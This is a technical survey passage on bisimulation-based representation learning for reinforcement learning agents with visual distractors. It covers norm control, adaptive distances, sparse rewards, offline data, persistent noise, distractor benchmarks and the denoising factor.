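With $C=100$, the vector $(60,\,80)$, of length 100, becomes $(30,\,40)$, of length 50. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also apply the limit to the transition model's predictions, because those predictions cause the growth. On the pole-balancing task without distractors, this change alone made DBC perform as well as plain SAC.

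Max normalisation stops the growth but doesn't remove its cause. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong report that all the latent vectors sometimes ended up close to the maximum length. The encoder can then separate observations only by direction, and two views of one pose may still be much too far apart. Max normalisation doesn't prevent collapse either, because the encoder can still map every observation to a single point within the limit.

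The code also applies the bound to a different distance from the one it trains. It limits the Euclidean length of the vectors, but the metric loss uses a Huber distance averaged over coordinates. If two opposite vectors of length 50 have 50 coordinates and their difference is spread evenly, they differ by 14.1 in each coordinate, which gives an averaged Huber distance of 13.6. The targets can be larger. A reward difference of 1 counts as 0.5 under the Huber formula, so a pair whose rewards differ by 1 at every step has a target of $0.5/0.01=50$.

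Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also tried the simpler remedy of weighting the reward and transition terms by 0.5 each. The bound falls to 1, and distances would grow only if the predictions were more than twice as far apart as the current vectors. This made DBC much more reliable on the pole-balancing task, although it discards most of the long-term information in the target. A reward difference ten steps away keeps only a thousandth of its weight, compared with 90% under a discount factor of 0.99. Their theorem for this case gives no useful guarantee, because it allows two observations at distance zero to differ in value by up to 196, on a scale where no two values can differ by more than 100. They suggest that the critic, which still uses the longer horizon, may supply the missing information, in which case a stable loss mattered more for DBC than an accurate target.

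### L2 normalisation and layer normalisation

SimSR keeps norms fixed by dividing every latent vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length 1. This is L2 normalisation. For such vectors, SimSR's cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance:

$$1-\cos(\psi_1,\psi_2)=\tfrac12\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|_2^2.$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite vectors. Vectors cannot grow in norm or all shrink to zero, but they can still collapse onto one direction.

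Target distances can be far larger than 2, the maximum cosine distance. Luo and colleagues point out that this can happen in a single step if two observations differ in reward by more than 2, as they can when rewards are summed over repeated actions. Small differences that persist have the same effect. If one gait earns 0.02 more than another at every step, the target distance with $\gamma=0.99$ is already $0.02/0.01=2$. A gait that earns 0.5 more at every step should be 50 away, but the encoder cannot place it further than 2. Three or more gaits also cannot all be opposite to one another. The average cosine distance is at most 1.5 among three unit vectors and at most about 1 among many.

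In such cases no encoder can reproduce the target distance. Luo and colleagues call this misspecification. SimSR can still keep views of the same state together, because distance zero is within its range, but it must compress the differences between states.

Layer normalisation controls the scale less rigidly. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier $\alpha$ and a learned offset $\beta$ to each coordinate:

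$$\operatorname{LayerNorm}(\psi)=\alpha\odot\frac{\psi-\operatorname{mean}(\psi)}{\operatorname{std}(\psi)}+\beta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. For example, $(1,2,3,6)$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ it becomes $(-1.07,-0.53,0,1.60)$, which has length 2. In general, if all the multipliers are equal and the offsets are zero, a vector with $k$ coordinates has length $\alpha\sqrt k$.

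With 50 coordinates and $\alpha=1$, that length is 7.1, so two vectors can be up to 14.1 apart. If training raises $\alpha$ to 7.1, they can be up to 100 apart, which covers the whole range of the target in the example with $C=100$. Luo and colleagues therefore used layer normalisation rather than L2 normalisation when they tested normalisation across methods, and most methods scored higher with it.

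Layer normalisation sets no fixed limit on latent distances, since $\alpha$ can keep growing. But the encoder can no longer increase distances just by scaling up the vectors before the normalisation, so growth has to come from $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are shared by all observations. DBC's image encoder already ends with a layer normalisation, which may be why the clearest explosion occurred on a task where the agent received measurements instead of images.

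### Distances that no set of points can match

Even with unlimited range, the latent distance may have the wrong shape. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and take four observations with deterministic futures. The agent earns nothing from H, 1 immediately from A, 1.11 after one step from B, and 1.23 after two steps from C, and there are no other rewards. Each of the three rewards is worth 1 after discounting, so H is at distance 1 from each of the others, and A, B and C are at distance 2 from one another.

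No arrangement of points, in any number of dimensions, has these straight-line distances. H would have to lie halfway between A and B and also halfway between A and C, which would put B and C in the same place.

The L1 distance fits this example exactly if H is at the origin and A, B and C each have the value 1 on a separate coordinate. More generally, when the physics and the policy are deterministic, the policy-dependent metric is the L1 distance between two sequences of discounted rewards. L1, DBC's original choice, therefore suits the target well, but an exact match may need one coordinate for each future step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first 50 steps account for only about 40% of the largest possible distance. The squared Euclidean distance also fits the example, as the result on the reduced MICo distance implies, but it too may need more dimensions than the encoder has.

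In *BeigeMaps*, Adhikary, Li and Boots (2024) argue that the usual objective is ill-defined because an exact embedding in a lower-dimensional space may not exist. They preserve short distances and allow long ones to be distorted. Their method turns behavioural distances into a kernel and trains the encoder to output the kernel's eigenfunctions. These functions of the observation capture the main patterns of similarity, so they can reveal clusters of states.

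A common kernel, $e^{-d}$, shows why such an approach puts little weight on long distances. Distances of 0 and 0.1 give similarities of 1 and 0.90, which are easy to tell apart, but distances of 5 and 50 give 0.007 and practically 0. This suits removing distractors, which depends on recognising pairs whose target distance is zero. However, long latent distances then give little information about how far apart two values may be. Adhikary and colleagues report that adding their method to earlier metric-based agents improved performance.

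### A distance that adapts to each pair

Roh and colleagues keep the usual target and change the latent distance instead. Their pairwise adaptive Mahalanobis distance (PAMD) weights directions in the latent space differently for each pair of vectors:

$$\delta(z_1,z_2)=\sqrt{(z_1-z_2)^\top\,\tilde G(z_1,z_2)\,(z_1-z_2)}.$$

The matrix $\tilde G$ contains the weights and is positive definite, so any two different vectors are a positive distance apart. Suppose two vectors differ by $(0.3,\,0.4)$, so their straight-line distance is 0.5. If $\tilde G$ gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, their distance is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.09+0.1\times0.16}\approx0.31$. Swapping the weights gives 0.39. The full matrix can also weight combinations of coordinates.

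A small network takes both latent vectors and outputs 1,275 numbers, which fill the lower triangle of a 50 by 50 matrix $L$. The method then computes

$$G_0(z_1,z_2)=LL^\top,\qquad \bar G=G_0(z_1,z_2)+G_0(z_2,z_1)+\lambda I,\qquad \tilde G=\frac{\bar G}{\operatorname{tr}(\bar G)}.$$

The product $LL^\top$ rules out negative weights. Adding the matrix for the reversed pair makes the distance symmetric, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps every weight above zero. Dividing by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, fixes the total weight at 1. Otherwise the network could match larger targets by scaling up the whole matrix, without the encoder moving any vectors. Roh and colleagues left out this division on two tasks, and performance fell on both.

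PAMD need not obey the triangle inequality. Two views of one state can also be close under PAMD even when their representations differ. If the vectors differ by 1 in a direction that encodes the background, and the matrix gives that direction a weight of 0.0001, their distance is 0.01. The actor and critic receive the vectors, not the distance, so they can still react to the background. A small PAMD distance is therefore weaker evidence than a small L1 distance that the encoder has filtered out the background.

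### Fitting the target with a frozen encoder

Roh and colleagues compared PAMD with a more flexible distance, a network that takes two latent vectors and can output any number. It had 194,041 parameters, close to PAMD's 193,915. They collected a fixed dataset from a SimSR agent on the walker's walk task and trained each distance to match its target on this data, once with the encoder frozen and once with the encoder trainable.

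With a frozen encoder, the unconstrained network quickly reduced the metric loss even though the representation stayed the same, while PAMD's loss levelled off well above zero. When the encoder could also change, PAMD's loss fell to about the level of the unconstrained network's. PAMD can therefore fit the target, but only if the encoder changes.

In full training on the same task, the agent with the unconstrained distance scored much worse than the one with PAMD. This is consistent with the distance network learning what the encoder should have learned, but the unconstrained network could also output negative or asymmetric distances, which may have harmed training in other ways. The test still shows that a low metric loss is not evidence of a good encoder when the distance is learned.

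### What PAMD was compared with

DBC's formula for the distance between Gaussian predictions assumes straight-line distance, so PAMD cannot simply replace it. Roh and colleagues therefore used a version of DBC that predicts a single next latent state, and changed only the distance. The scores are averages over five runs in front of the plain background:

| Task | Environment steps | DBC with Gaussian predictions | Deterministic DBC | Deterministic DBC with PAMD |
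|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | 200,000 | 696 | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah run | 1 million | 310 | 350 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 150,000 | 577 | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper hop | 2 million | 67 | 33 | 181 |

PAMD improved every score. On hopper hop, part of its gain over deterministic DBC only recovers what was lost by switching away from Gaussian predictions, but PAMD's score of 181 is still far above the 67 for DBC with Gaussian predictions. On cheetah run, simpler versions that weighted each coordinate separately did not match the full matrix. PAMD also includes a small extra loss that discourages equal weights, and the reported ablations don't separate its effect from that of the adaptive distance.

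Adding PAMD to SimSR raised the score from 778 to 878 on cheetah run and from 220 to 250 on hopper hop. SimSR without PAMD did much better on cheetah run than DBC with PAMD, so other differences between the two methods matter more on that task than the shape of the distance. The PAMD distance never exceeds the straight-line distance, which is at most 2 between SimSR's unit vectors. If the agent with PAMD kept SimSR's normalisation, as the description of the experiments implies, many target distances were still too large to represent, so the improvement cannot have come from an exact embedding.

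Only one experiment used distractors. Roh and colleagues put colour-shifted natural videos behind the cheetah and compared deterministic DBC with and without PAMD, again over five runs. The agent with PAMD stayed clearly ahead, and the agent without it lost more of its score. But DBC is a weak baseline, since Luo and colleagues found that it did worse than plain SAC and DeepMDP. The video test didn't include SAC, DeepMDP, SimSR or DBC with max normalisation, so it doesn't show whether an adaptive distance handles distractors better than a simpler objective or a fixed distance with well-controlled norms. It also measured only returns, and an agent that already does better in front of a plain sky may keep its lead in front of a video without filtering out more of the video.

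## Sparse rewards, stored data and noise that persists over time

Normalisation keeps latent distances in a sensible range, but it cannot supply information missing from the data. A metric loss trains the representation using only reward differences and next states. Even a correct implementation can fail if rewards almost never differ, if a fixed dataset is missing transitions, or if the noise carries over from one step to the next.

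### Before the first reward

Suppose an agent has to pass through ten doors in a row. Each door has two handles, one that opens it and one that sends the agent back to the start. The only reward lies behind the last door. An agent that picks handles at random gets through once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ attempts on average. Until it first succeeds, every reward in its buffer is zero, just as it would be in an environment with no reward.

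The true bisimulation metric is positive between different doors, because the same actions can lead to the reward from one and not from another. But until the agent has seen a reward, the metric it learns cannot distinguish between states, so the representation doesn't help it find the reward. Efroni and colleagues raise this as an objection to bisimulation as a basis for exploration, and cite a result by Modi and colleagues that no agent can learn the metric from a reasonable amount of data.

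Merging the doors in the example makes the reward much harder to reach. Suppose five doors open with the left handle and five with the right. A policy that receives the same vector at every door must choose left with the same probability $p$ each time, so it succeeds with probability $p^5(1-p)^5$, which is at most 1 in 1,024. An agent that could tell the doors apart could remember which handle had failed at each one, so it would make at most ten mistakes and reach the reward by its eleventh attempt.

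The symptom is an average latent distance close to zero while returns stay flat.

### Intrinsic rewards and action prediction

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself when its transition model fails to predict the next latent state:

$$r_I=\min\Big(R_{\max,I},\;\frac{\eta_r}{2n}\,\big\|\hat\mu(\phi(x),a)-\phi(x')\big\|_2^2\Big).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the predicted mean, $n$ is the number of coordinates, $\eta_r$ scales the bonus and $R_{\max,I}$ caps it. If the prediction is off by 0.2 in each of 50 coordinates and $\eta_r=1$, the bonus is $50\times0.04/100=0.02$. The agent adds this bonus to the task's reward, so it also enters the target distance. As the model improves, the bonus should shrink, leaving the distance defined by the task alone.

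The agent measures the bonus in the latent space, so flaws in the encoder distort it. If the encoder has already collapsed to one vector, the next latent state is perfectly predictable and the bonus is zero. If the encoder still represents random flicker, the agent earns a bonus for watching the flicker, so its total reward no longer depends only on the task-relevant state.

Their other addition works against collapse directly. A small network $g$ takes two consecutive latent states and predicts the action between them, which is called inverse dynamics. The loss is

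$$J_{\text{ID}}=\frac{\eta_d}{n_a}\,\big\|a-g(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big\|_1,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of controls and $\eta_d$ is a weight. If actions are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, a constant representation leaves an average error of 0.5 per control, so the encoder can lower this loss only by keeping some information about the agent's effects. A video that the agent can't influence does not help it predict actions.

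Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested the additions on simple control tasks with Gaussian noise appended to the measurements, using ten runs per method. In the pole-balancing task with the narrow reward zone, SAC succeeded without noise but failed with it, while DBC with max normalisation and the intrinsic reward still solved the task. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, scores stayed near zero for every method without the intrinsic reward. DBC with the intrinsic reward but no normalisation was unstable and also failed. Adding normalisation, which bounds the distances, let the agent succeed, and action prediction made learning faster and steadier.

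The results from images are less striking. On a pole-swinging task with sparse rewards and a video background, DBC made no progress in a million steps. The full method and plain SAC both learned the task, though SAC started learning later. These tests used all three changes together, so they don't show which one helped. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong say they had no principled way to set the weights of the two additions.

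### A reward difference that is never zero

A more recent remedy changes the distance itself. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the observed reward difference with a difference between predicted rewards. A network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the reward for each latent state and action, and the target uses

$$\Delta_R(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb E\big[\,|\hat r(x_1,a_1)-\hat r(x_2,a_2)|\,\big],$$

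where $\hat r$ is a random draw from the predicted distribution. The network's standard deviation $\sigma$ can never fall below a small minimum, so two draws almost always differ, even where every true reward is zero.

Liang and colleagues prove that the average distance in such a region is positive and at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\sigma.$$

With their discount factor of 0.97, this is about 0.004 at their minimum $\sigma$ of 0.0001 and about 38 at their maximum of 1.

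A positive distance may still be uninformative. If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere and transitions are deterministic, every pair in the region gets the same target, including two views of one state. RAP subtracts the variance of the rewards, which is intended to remove this error. The theorem therefore rules out complete collapse, but the representation may still separate backgrounds as readily as poses.

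The network also learns to predict the discounted sum of the next few rewards, which probably does more to separate states. Once the agent has found a reward, the states leading up to it get different predictions. Liang and colleagues also speculate that early in training the network may predict rewards for similar transitions, which would spread the information further.

Their method, TEB, also uses the distance to guide exploration. It averages the predicted rewards and next latent states in a batch to form an anchor, and defines a potential $\Phi(x)$ as the distance from $x$ to that anchor. The bonus for a step is

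$$F=\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x).$$

If a step raises the potential from 2.0 to 2.3, the bonus is $0.97\times2.3-2.0=0.23$. Stepping back gives a bonus of $-0.36$. The agent gains by moving away from what is typical, but not by going back and forth. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the start, which no action can change, so the best policy stays the same. The proof assumes that $\Phi$ is a fixed function of the state. In the algorithm, $\Phi$ also depends on the chosen action and on an anchor that changes with each batch, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the trained agent.

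Liang and colleagues tested TEB on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The tasks used images as input and had sparse rewards. The table gives the best success rates, averaged over three runs. ICM is an exploration method that rewards prediction errors and learns its representation by predicting actions.

| Task | TEB | RAP | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 93% | 50% | 76% |
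| Pick and place | 98% | 78% | 96% |
| Push back | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| Box close | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Stick pull | 88% | 63% | 72% |
| Coffee push | 92% | 79% | 87% |

RAP uses observed rewards and has no exploration bonus, yet it solved every task at least half the time. Sparse rewards evidently slow a metric-based agent but don't always collapse its encoder, perhaps because the other losses and random exploration help the agent reach its first rewards. In a separate test without an exploration bonus, predicted rewards did better than observed ones on two of three tasks, which is the most direct evidence for the new distance.

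The bonus's weight needed tuning. It was 1 on most tasks, 0.05 on stick pull and 10 on push back, the task where TEB's lead over the next-best method was largest. Liang and colleagues consider the weight simple to choose, because they set it to keep the initial bonus below 0.05.

The TEB experiments also measured exploration in mazes without any reward. In one square maze, TEB covered 87% of the area in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best alternative, but in a maze with a bottleneck the figures were 47% and 46%. The agent received its exact coordinates in the mazes and trained no encoder, so these results are evidence for the bonus but not for the representation. None of the experiments varied the distractors to test whether the encoder ignored them.

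### Transitions missing from a stored dataset

Several studies found that metric-based encoders did much worse than other encoders in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. This is surprising because the policy that collected the data never changes, so the target distance of a policy-dependent metric doesn't change either.

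Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to missing transitions. Since the true target distance is unknown, the metric loss uses an estimate computed from latent distances one step later. They prove that the latent distance is correct if it matches this estimate for every pair of states the policy can visit. This guarantee no longer holds if the dataset leaves out some of those pairs, even if the match is exact on the rest.

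The counterexample needs only two transitions. Both rewards are zero, and the true distance between the current observations is zero. Suppose the encoder places the current observations 1 apart and the next observations $1/0.99\approx1.01$ apart. The target is then $0+0.99\times1.01=1$, so the loss is zero. The dataset contains no transitions that start from the next observations, so no other part of the loss corrects the distance between them.

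This matters for distractors because two views of one pose move closer together only if the distances between their successors also shrink, and that shrinkage stops where the recording ends. The effect reaches far back: an arbitrary distance 100 steps ahead still contributes $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$ of its size to the current target. An online agent may eventually visit the missing observations, but Zang and colleagues trained the encoder on the dataset first and then froze it while the agent learned its policy, so later training could not correct it.

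The first correction is an asymmetric loss, which weights the squared error by $\tau$ when the target is larger than the latent distance and by $1-\tau$ otherwise. The encoder then learns an expectile, a kind of average that leans towards the larger targets when $\tau$ is above 0.5. For example, if the same pair has targets of 1 and 3 equally often, the ordinary squared loss gives a distance of 2. With $\tau=0.7$, the distance $m$ satisfies $0.7(3-m)=0.3(m-1)$, which gives $m=2.4$.

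As $\tau$ approaches 1 in a deterministic environment, the distance approaches the largest value that any actions in the dataset can produce. Zang and colleagues argue that this makes the encoder rely on pairs that the data actually cover. But the correction doesn't remove their own counterexample, because the error there is exactly zero and reweighting leaves it at zero. The correction acts as regularisation, and the support for it is mainly experimental.

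The expectile may also work against the removal of noise. The bisimulation metric compares two observations under the same action and takes the worst case over actions, but the expectile's limit allows a different action for each observation. In that limit, if the dataset contains two actions with different rewards in one pose, two views of that pose end up a positive distance apart. The main experiments use $\tau$ values of 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo, which go only part of the way towards the limit.

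Their second correction is for SimSR, whose cosine distance cannot represent large targets. They rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward difference by $1-\gamma$:

$$\text{target}=(1-\gamma)\,|r_1-r_2|+\gamma\,\delta\big(\bar\phi(x_1'),\bar\phi(x_2')\big).$$

The largest possible target is now 1 instead of 100. Without this scaling, two easily monitored symptoms appeared on a dataset from a running robot. The targets stayed above the latent distances throughout training, and the representation used fewer and fewer independent dimensions.

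On 12 datasets of exact measurements, SimSR without reward scaling came close to failing on every one. With scaling, it roughly matched an agent that learned directly from the measurements, and the asymmetric loss raised its scores further. MICo's distances are not limited as SimSR's are, and scaling its rewards hurt its performance.

On eight image datasets of the walker and cheetah, both corrections together raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to over 4,000. The asymmetric loss alone raised MICo's from 2,715 to about 3,250. Corrected SimSR also beat an encoder based on HOMER, which scored 3,571, slightly more than uncorrected SimSR. But the ranking varied between datasets. On expert recordings of the walker, corrected SimSR scored 580, while an encoder trained only to predict actions scored 850. The comparison had no video backgrounds, so it shows that the corrections improve learning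 from incomplete data, but not that they help encoders ignore distractors.

### Noise that carries over from step to step

Persistent noise is a problem even with unlimited data and frequent rewards, because training removes noise more slowly when it is more predictable. Suppose the noise keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value from one step to the next and adds fresh randomness. If two views of the same state differ by 1 in this noise, they will differ by $\rho$ on average one step later. With equal rewards and a perfect transition model, the target distance between the views is $\gamma\rho$ times their current distance. With $\gamma=0.99$, the distance takes about 6 full updates to halve for $\rho=0.9$ and about 35 for $\rho=0.99$.

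*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tests how noise affects the representation learned by a DBC agent in a two-dimensional maze. The agent observes its coordinates and five dimensions of Gaussian noise, and its reward is the negative distance to a goal. When the noise was independent at every step, the representation varied far less with the noise than with the agent's position. When the noise was correlated over time, its influence on the representation rose sharply, although the noise still had no effect on reward or movement.

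The proposed explanation is that the transition model learns to predict the noise, which keeps the representations of two views apart even when the views differ only in noise. In support of this, the model's predicted means also varied with the noise, and during training this variation followed nearly the same curve as the variation in the representation.

The matching curves don't show which came first. The transition model takes the latent state as input, so if the encoder represents persistent noise for any reason, the model's predictions will vary with that noise too. Stopping the model's loss from training the encoder would distinguish the two possibilities. MICo has no transition model and its targets shrink just as slowly, so the problem doesn't require one.

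The experiment also used DBC's public code, whose mismatched distance formulas can push two views apart when the noise persists, so part of the measured effect may come from the code rather than the objective.

A shorter horizon may help. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong used a variant of DBC to stabilise it in which the reward and transition terms each have weight 0.5. With these weights, the distance between two views halves with every full update even if the noise never changes, but most of the long-term information in the target is also lost. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* instead recommends replacing prediction and reward with empowerment, an objective based on how much the agent can influence its future.

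### An encoder fitted to one reward

Even when the metric works as intended, it can make the representation less sensitive to features that the agent controls but that don't affect the reward. In a second version of the same maze, the reward depended only on how close the agent was to a target $x$ coordinate. The representation became much less sensitive to the $y$ coordinate, although the agent could still control it.

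In an open area, merging positions with the same $x$ and different $y$ does no harm on that task, because they give the same rewards after any sequence of actions and are therefore bisimilar. If a wall blocked movement along $x$ at some values of $y$, the metric would keep them apart. But if the agent later has to reach the point $(10,10)$ with the encoder frozen, it cannot distinguish $y=2$ from $y=10$, and further policy training cannot recover the difference.

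*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proves that, in general, if the reward depends only on control-relevant features, the bisimulation relation that merges the most states always ignores the irrelevant noise, but may also discard control-relevant features that don't affect the reward. In the extreme case of a zero-reward world, every feature is irrelevant to the reward. How much an encoder can transfer between two tasks therefore depends on how much they share, as walking, standing and running do in DBC's transfer test.

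This makes a metric-based encoder a risky choice for pretraining when the later task is unknown. The offline experiments don't test that risk, because the encoder and the policy were trained on the same reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point to a related danger in safety-critical systems, where an encoder may discard something that never mattered in training but matters in a new situation. For example, a delivery robot trained in empty corridors could learn to ignore people, because its rewards never depended on them.

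## Testing whether an encoder has dropped the noise

An agent can score well with a video playing in the background even if its encoder still represents the video, because the actor and critic can learn to ignore that part of the latent state. In tests by Freed and colleagues, DreamerV3 had the highest average return on two robot-arm tasks set in front of real indoor scenes, but its latent states clustered mainly by scene.

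A low return is also ambiguous, because the encoder may have kept the noise or lost the robot's pose, or the agent may not have found enough reward. It isn't obvious which score counts as complete failure. Stone and colleagues estimated that score with a "blind" agent whose camera points away from the robot. In their medium setting with moving distractors, the best methods barely beat this agent.

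A more direct test compares the encoder's outputs for images with the same task-relevant state but different noise. This requires a simulator, since a real camera can't record the same moment twice with different backgrounds. The experimenter also has to choose what kind of noise to add and whether the agent sees that noise during training.

### Four rules for the noise

Luo and colleagues write each kind of noise as an exogenous block MDP, with a rule for how the hidden variable $\xi$ changes from one step to the next:

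| Noise | Rule for $\xi$ | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | $\xi_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$, drawn afresh at every step | The state with $\xi_t$ appended, or the robot in front of flickering pixels |
| Gaussian with random projection | The same | $A\,(s_t,\xi_t)$, where $A$ is a fixed random matrix |
| Fixed image | $\xi_{t+1}=\xi_t$ | The robot in front of one picture |
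| Video | $\xi_{t+1}=(\xi_t+1)\bmod N$ | The robot in front of frame $\xi_t$ |

An encoder can, in principle, easily remove appended Gaussian noise by giving the extra inputs zero weight. The random projection prevents this by mixing state and noise in every number the agent receives. For the walker, a 56 by 56 matrix mixes 24 measurements with 32 noise values. The matrix is invertible, so the oracle encoder still exists.

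In a version with one state variable $s$ and one noise variable $\xi$, let the agent observe $x=(s+2\xi,\;s-\xi)$. With $s=1$, it sees $(9,-3)$ when $\xi=4$ and $(-3,3)$ when $\xi=-2$. Both numbers change although the state does not. The encoder has to find the combination in which the noise cancels, $(x_1+2x_2)/3$, which gives 1 in both cases. If it weights $x_2$ by 1.9 instead of 2, a noise term of $0.1\xi/3$ remains. At the largest noise level in Luo and colleagues' tests, $\sigma=8$, this term has a standard deviation of about 0.27.

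The video backgrounds come from ten-second clips of driving. Each run loops through four or five clips, which total $N=1{,}000$ frames. A run lasts about two million steps, so the agent sees each frame hundreds of times. The background fills 92.6% of the image in the walker tasks and 99.7% in the point-mass task, which has the smallest body.

Luo and colleagues' fixed image stays the same for an entire training run, so the noise has only one value and the training data contain no evidence that the background could be different. Stone and colleagues' static setting picks a new frame for each episode, so $\xi$ is constant within an episode but varies between episodes.

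The rule for $\xi$ is the same for grey and coloured footage, but the difficulty differs. Work on metric learning usually uses greyscale video, even in some papers whose figures show coloured backgrounds. Luo and colleagues found greyscale video barely harder than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP, so a good return on it is weak evidence that the encoder has filtered out the noise.

### What the benchmarks vary

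The Distracting Control Suite uses a difficulty parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, to control how far the camera moves and how much the colours change. In the easy setting, $\beta$ is 0.1, so the camera moves through angles of up to 9 degrees and the background comes from four videos. The medium setting doubles all three numbers.

When the distractors move, each colour changes in small random steps and stays within a maximum distance of its original value. The camera's velocity also changes in random steps, so $\xi$ has to include the velocity as well as the position. Since the colour changes affect the robot itself, an encoder can't remove all the noise by masking out the background.

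Distractors lower the score more in combination than their separate effects suggest. With the easy setting's moving distractors, SAC with random cropping kept 72% of its score without distractors when only the camera moved, 80% when only colours changed and 75% when only the background changed. If these effects multiplied, the agent would keep 43% with all three together, but it kept 32%.

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB) uses similar robots but trains agents only on a clean, fixed background. According to Luo and colleagues, the random colours and videos appear only at test time, and the benchmark mainly favours methods based on data augmentation.

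*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) provides data for offline learning, with a million steps for each combination of task, distractor setting and behaviour quality, which ranges from random to expert. The tasks are three kinds of locomotion and seven mazes. The locomotion data have either no distractors, static distractors or moving distractors, and the mazes vary in the textures and colours of their walls and floors.

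Every image in DMC-VB comes with the exact state, so Ortiz and colleagues can train one policy on states and another on images. They call the difference in performance the representation gap. Part of this gap is unrelated to distractors, because reading a pose from an image is hard even against a plain background. Suppose the policy trained on states scores 100 points more than one trained on clean images and 300 more than one trained on images with video backgrounds. Then the distractors account for only 200 points of the 300-point gap.

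The DreamerV3 example uses the Realistic ManiSkill benchmark. A robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of an indoor scene. The simulator picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout.

In all these benchmarks, the distractors mostly look different from the object that matters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use distractors that look like that object in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. They use three environments: an agent moving between two rooms, a disc pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. For the first two, they cut the moving target out of other recordings, recolour it and paste up to eight copies into the scene. For the arm, they tile several recoloured scenes into one image. The distractors move like a real target, but the agent's actions don't affect them.

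A text instruction specifies which object matters, so the same image can have different task-relevant states under different instructions. Every image with distractors is paired with a clean one from the same moment of the same recording, so we can measure exactly how much the distractors change the representation.

### Noise seen and unseen in training

In-distribution evaluation tests the agent with the same noise as in training. In out-of-distribution evaluation, the task keeps the same starting states, transitions and rewards, but the noise follows a different distribution. For example, Luo and colleagues train on clips from a set of 817 and test on clips from a separate set of 90.

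An encoder can pass an in-distribution test by learning to handle 1,000 familiar frames, even if it can't ignore a new video. Realistic ManiSkill has the same limitation because training and evaluation use the same 88 scenes. An encoder that fails on unseen videos may never have filtered out the noise, or it may have filtered out the training videos in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Most earlier work on metric learning tested only on unseen videos, and Luo and colleagues criticise it for confusing robustness with generalisation. They run both tests and report the difference between the two returns.

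Training on clean images and testing with distractors is a different kind of test. During training, the agent never sees the same pose in front of two backgrounds, so a metric loss has no pairs from which to learn that the background is irrelevant. Shen and colleagues tested their models both ways and found that training with the same number of distractors as in the test did not reliably restore the performance of standard world models, so unfamiliarity with the distractors was not the only problem.

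### The denoising factor

Luo and colleagues' denoising factor compares two average distances. For each observation $x$ that the agent encounters under its policy $\pi$, they generate positive examples $x_+$, which show the same task-relevant state with newly drawn noise. For a video, this means rendering the same pose in front of randomly chosen frames. The positive score is the average latent distance from $x$ to these examples:

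$$\operatorname{Pos}=\mathbb E\big[\delta(\phi(x),\phi(x_+))\big].$$

The negative score is the average distance between $x$ and another observation $x_-$ drawn independently from those the agent encounters:

$$\operatorname{Neg}=\mathbb E\big[\delta(\phi(x),\phi(x_-))\big].$$

The denoising factor is

$$\operatorname{DF}=\frac{\operatorname{Neg}-\operatorname{Pos}}{\operatorname{Neg}+\operatorname{Pos}}.$$

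If views of one state are 0.2 apart on average and random pairs are 0.8 apart, the denoising factor is $(0.8-0.2)/(0.8+0.2)=0.6$. Doubling the length of every latent vector doubles both averages and leaves the factor unchanged, so it can be used to compare encoders with different norms. The oracle encoder scores 1, while an encoder that represents only the noise scores about 0, because two views of one state then differ as much as any random pair. Luo and colleagues estimate the averages from 16 positive and 16 negative examples per observation.

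The denoising factor depends on the choice of $\delta$. In the coin-flip example, a perfectly learned MICo distance is 4.5 between two views of the same state and 5.5 between views of different states. A random pair shows the same state half the time, so its average distance is $(4.5+5.5)/2=5.0$. The denoising factor is then only $(5.0-4.5)/(5.0+4.5)\approx0.05$, even though the distance ignores the background completely.

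Luo and colleagues attribute MICo's relatively low scores in their experiments to these non-zero self-distances, but an imperfect fit is a more likely cause. They compute the denoising factor with straight-line distance for every method, and the straight-line distance from a vector to itself is always zero. MICo's own latent distance can represent a non-zero self-distance through the length of a vector, so an encoder that fitted the MICo distance exactly for every pair, including each image with itself, would give both views the same vector and score 1.

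A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee perfect denoising. Suppose an encoder for the park path outputs 0 for the first five positions and 1 for the last five, regardless of what the ducks do. The positive score is 0 and the negative score is 0.5, so the denoising factor is 1, although the encoder merges ten positions into two. The factor detects under-abstraction but can miss severe over-abstraction. It is also uninformative if training and testing use one fixed image, because every positive example is then identical to the original and any encoder that separates at least some poses scores 1.

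### Scoring every encoder under the same policy

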